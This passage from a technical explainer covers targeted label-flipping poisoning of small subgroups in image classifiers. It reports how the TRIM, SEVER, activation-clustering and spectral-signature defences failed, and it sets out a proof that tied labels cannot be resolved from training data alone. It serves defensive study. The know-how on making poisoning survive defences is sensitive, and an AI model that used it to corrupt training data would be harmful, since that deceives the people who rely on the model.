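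When the mislabelled images are replicas, finding 80% of them may be far from enough. Suppose a defender deletes 13 of the 16 mislabelled ships, leaving three, and retrains. By the balance formula, the correct label's probability would recover to only 25% if the original image is in the training set. If it is not, the earlier estimate of the other ships' support implies at most 12%.

### Defences that failed for groups

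Jagielski and colleagues tested four defences on their attacks against groups of faces. TRIM repeatedly trains a model and drops the examples with the highest losses. SEVER drops those with unusual gradients. Both received the exact number of poison samples, which a real defender would not know. These are the rises in error for four of the worst-affected groups with two mislabelled faces for each clean one, in percentage points:

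| Group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| Second | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| Third | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| Fourth | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM completely undid the damage in one group and slightly increased it in another. Its results varied just as much when there was one mislabelled face for every two clean ones.

Two defences designed for backdoors did worse. Activation clustering, which splits each category's features into two clusters and flags a suspicious one, found all the poison in the group tested. But it deleted so many clean images that the training set shrank by 25.7%. The group's error still rose by 18.8 points, compared with 22.2 without the defence, and the error on other faces rose by 3.8 points. Spectral signatures, which flags examples that stand out along the main direction of variation in the features, found 45% of the poison, and the group's error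 rose by 29.0 points, more than with no defence.

Jagielski and colleagues used artificial data to illustrate one reason for TRIM's failures. They added 30 mislabelled points to a group of 20 clean ones. The wrong label was then more common in the group, so the classifier learned it, and the correctly labelled points had the highest losses. TRIM deleted those points, which made the attack more effective.

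### When no algorithm can tell which labels are right

Jagielski and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably protect a classifier that assigns one label to each group using only the labels within that group. Their proof uses the tie between labels described earlier.

Suppose the smallest group contains 40 cats and the attacker adds a copy of each one labelled "dog". Each picture now appears once with each label. The training set would be identical if the animals were dogs and the attacker had added the "cat" copies. A method that uses only this training set has to treat both cases the same way, so it cannot reliably choose the correct label in both.

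This reasoning applies to nearest-neighbour classifiers, some linear models with more weights than training examples, and certain wide, shallow networks with early stopping. Early stopping protects these networks from a minority of wrong labels, but it doesn't help when the labels are tied. Deep networks only partly meet the theorem's conditions because they also learn from images outside the group.

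The theorem assumes that the defender has no information beyond the training set. A trusted set of carefully labelled images can resolve the ambiguity by showing that the animals in the group are cats, but only if it includes images from that group. A random trusted set of 1,000 images would include about five from a group that makes up 0.5% of the data, but would have a 61% chance of including none from a group that makes up 0.05%. Jagielski and colleagues therefore note that a defender needs to know which groups an attacker might choose. If the target is a single image, other trusted images may not resemble it closely enough, and someone may have to check its label directly.

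A defender can also use a pretrained network such as DINOv2 to compare a disputed group of images with the rest of each category, which brings in labels from outside the group. This works if the disputed animals clearly look like other cats. It helps much less when they look about equally like cats and dogs, judging by the results for Dey and Islam's harder pairs.
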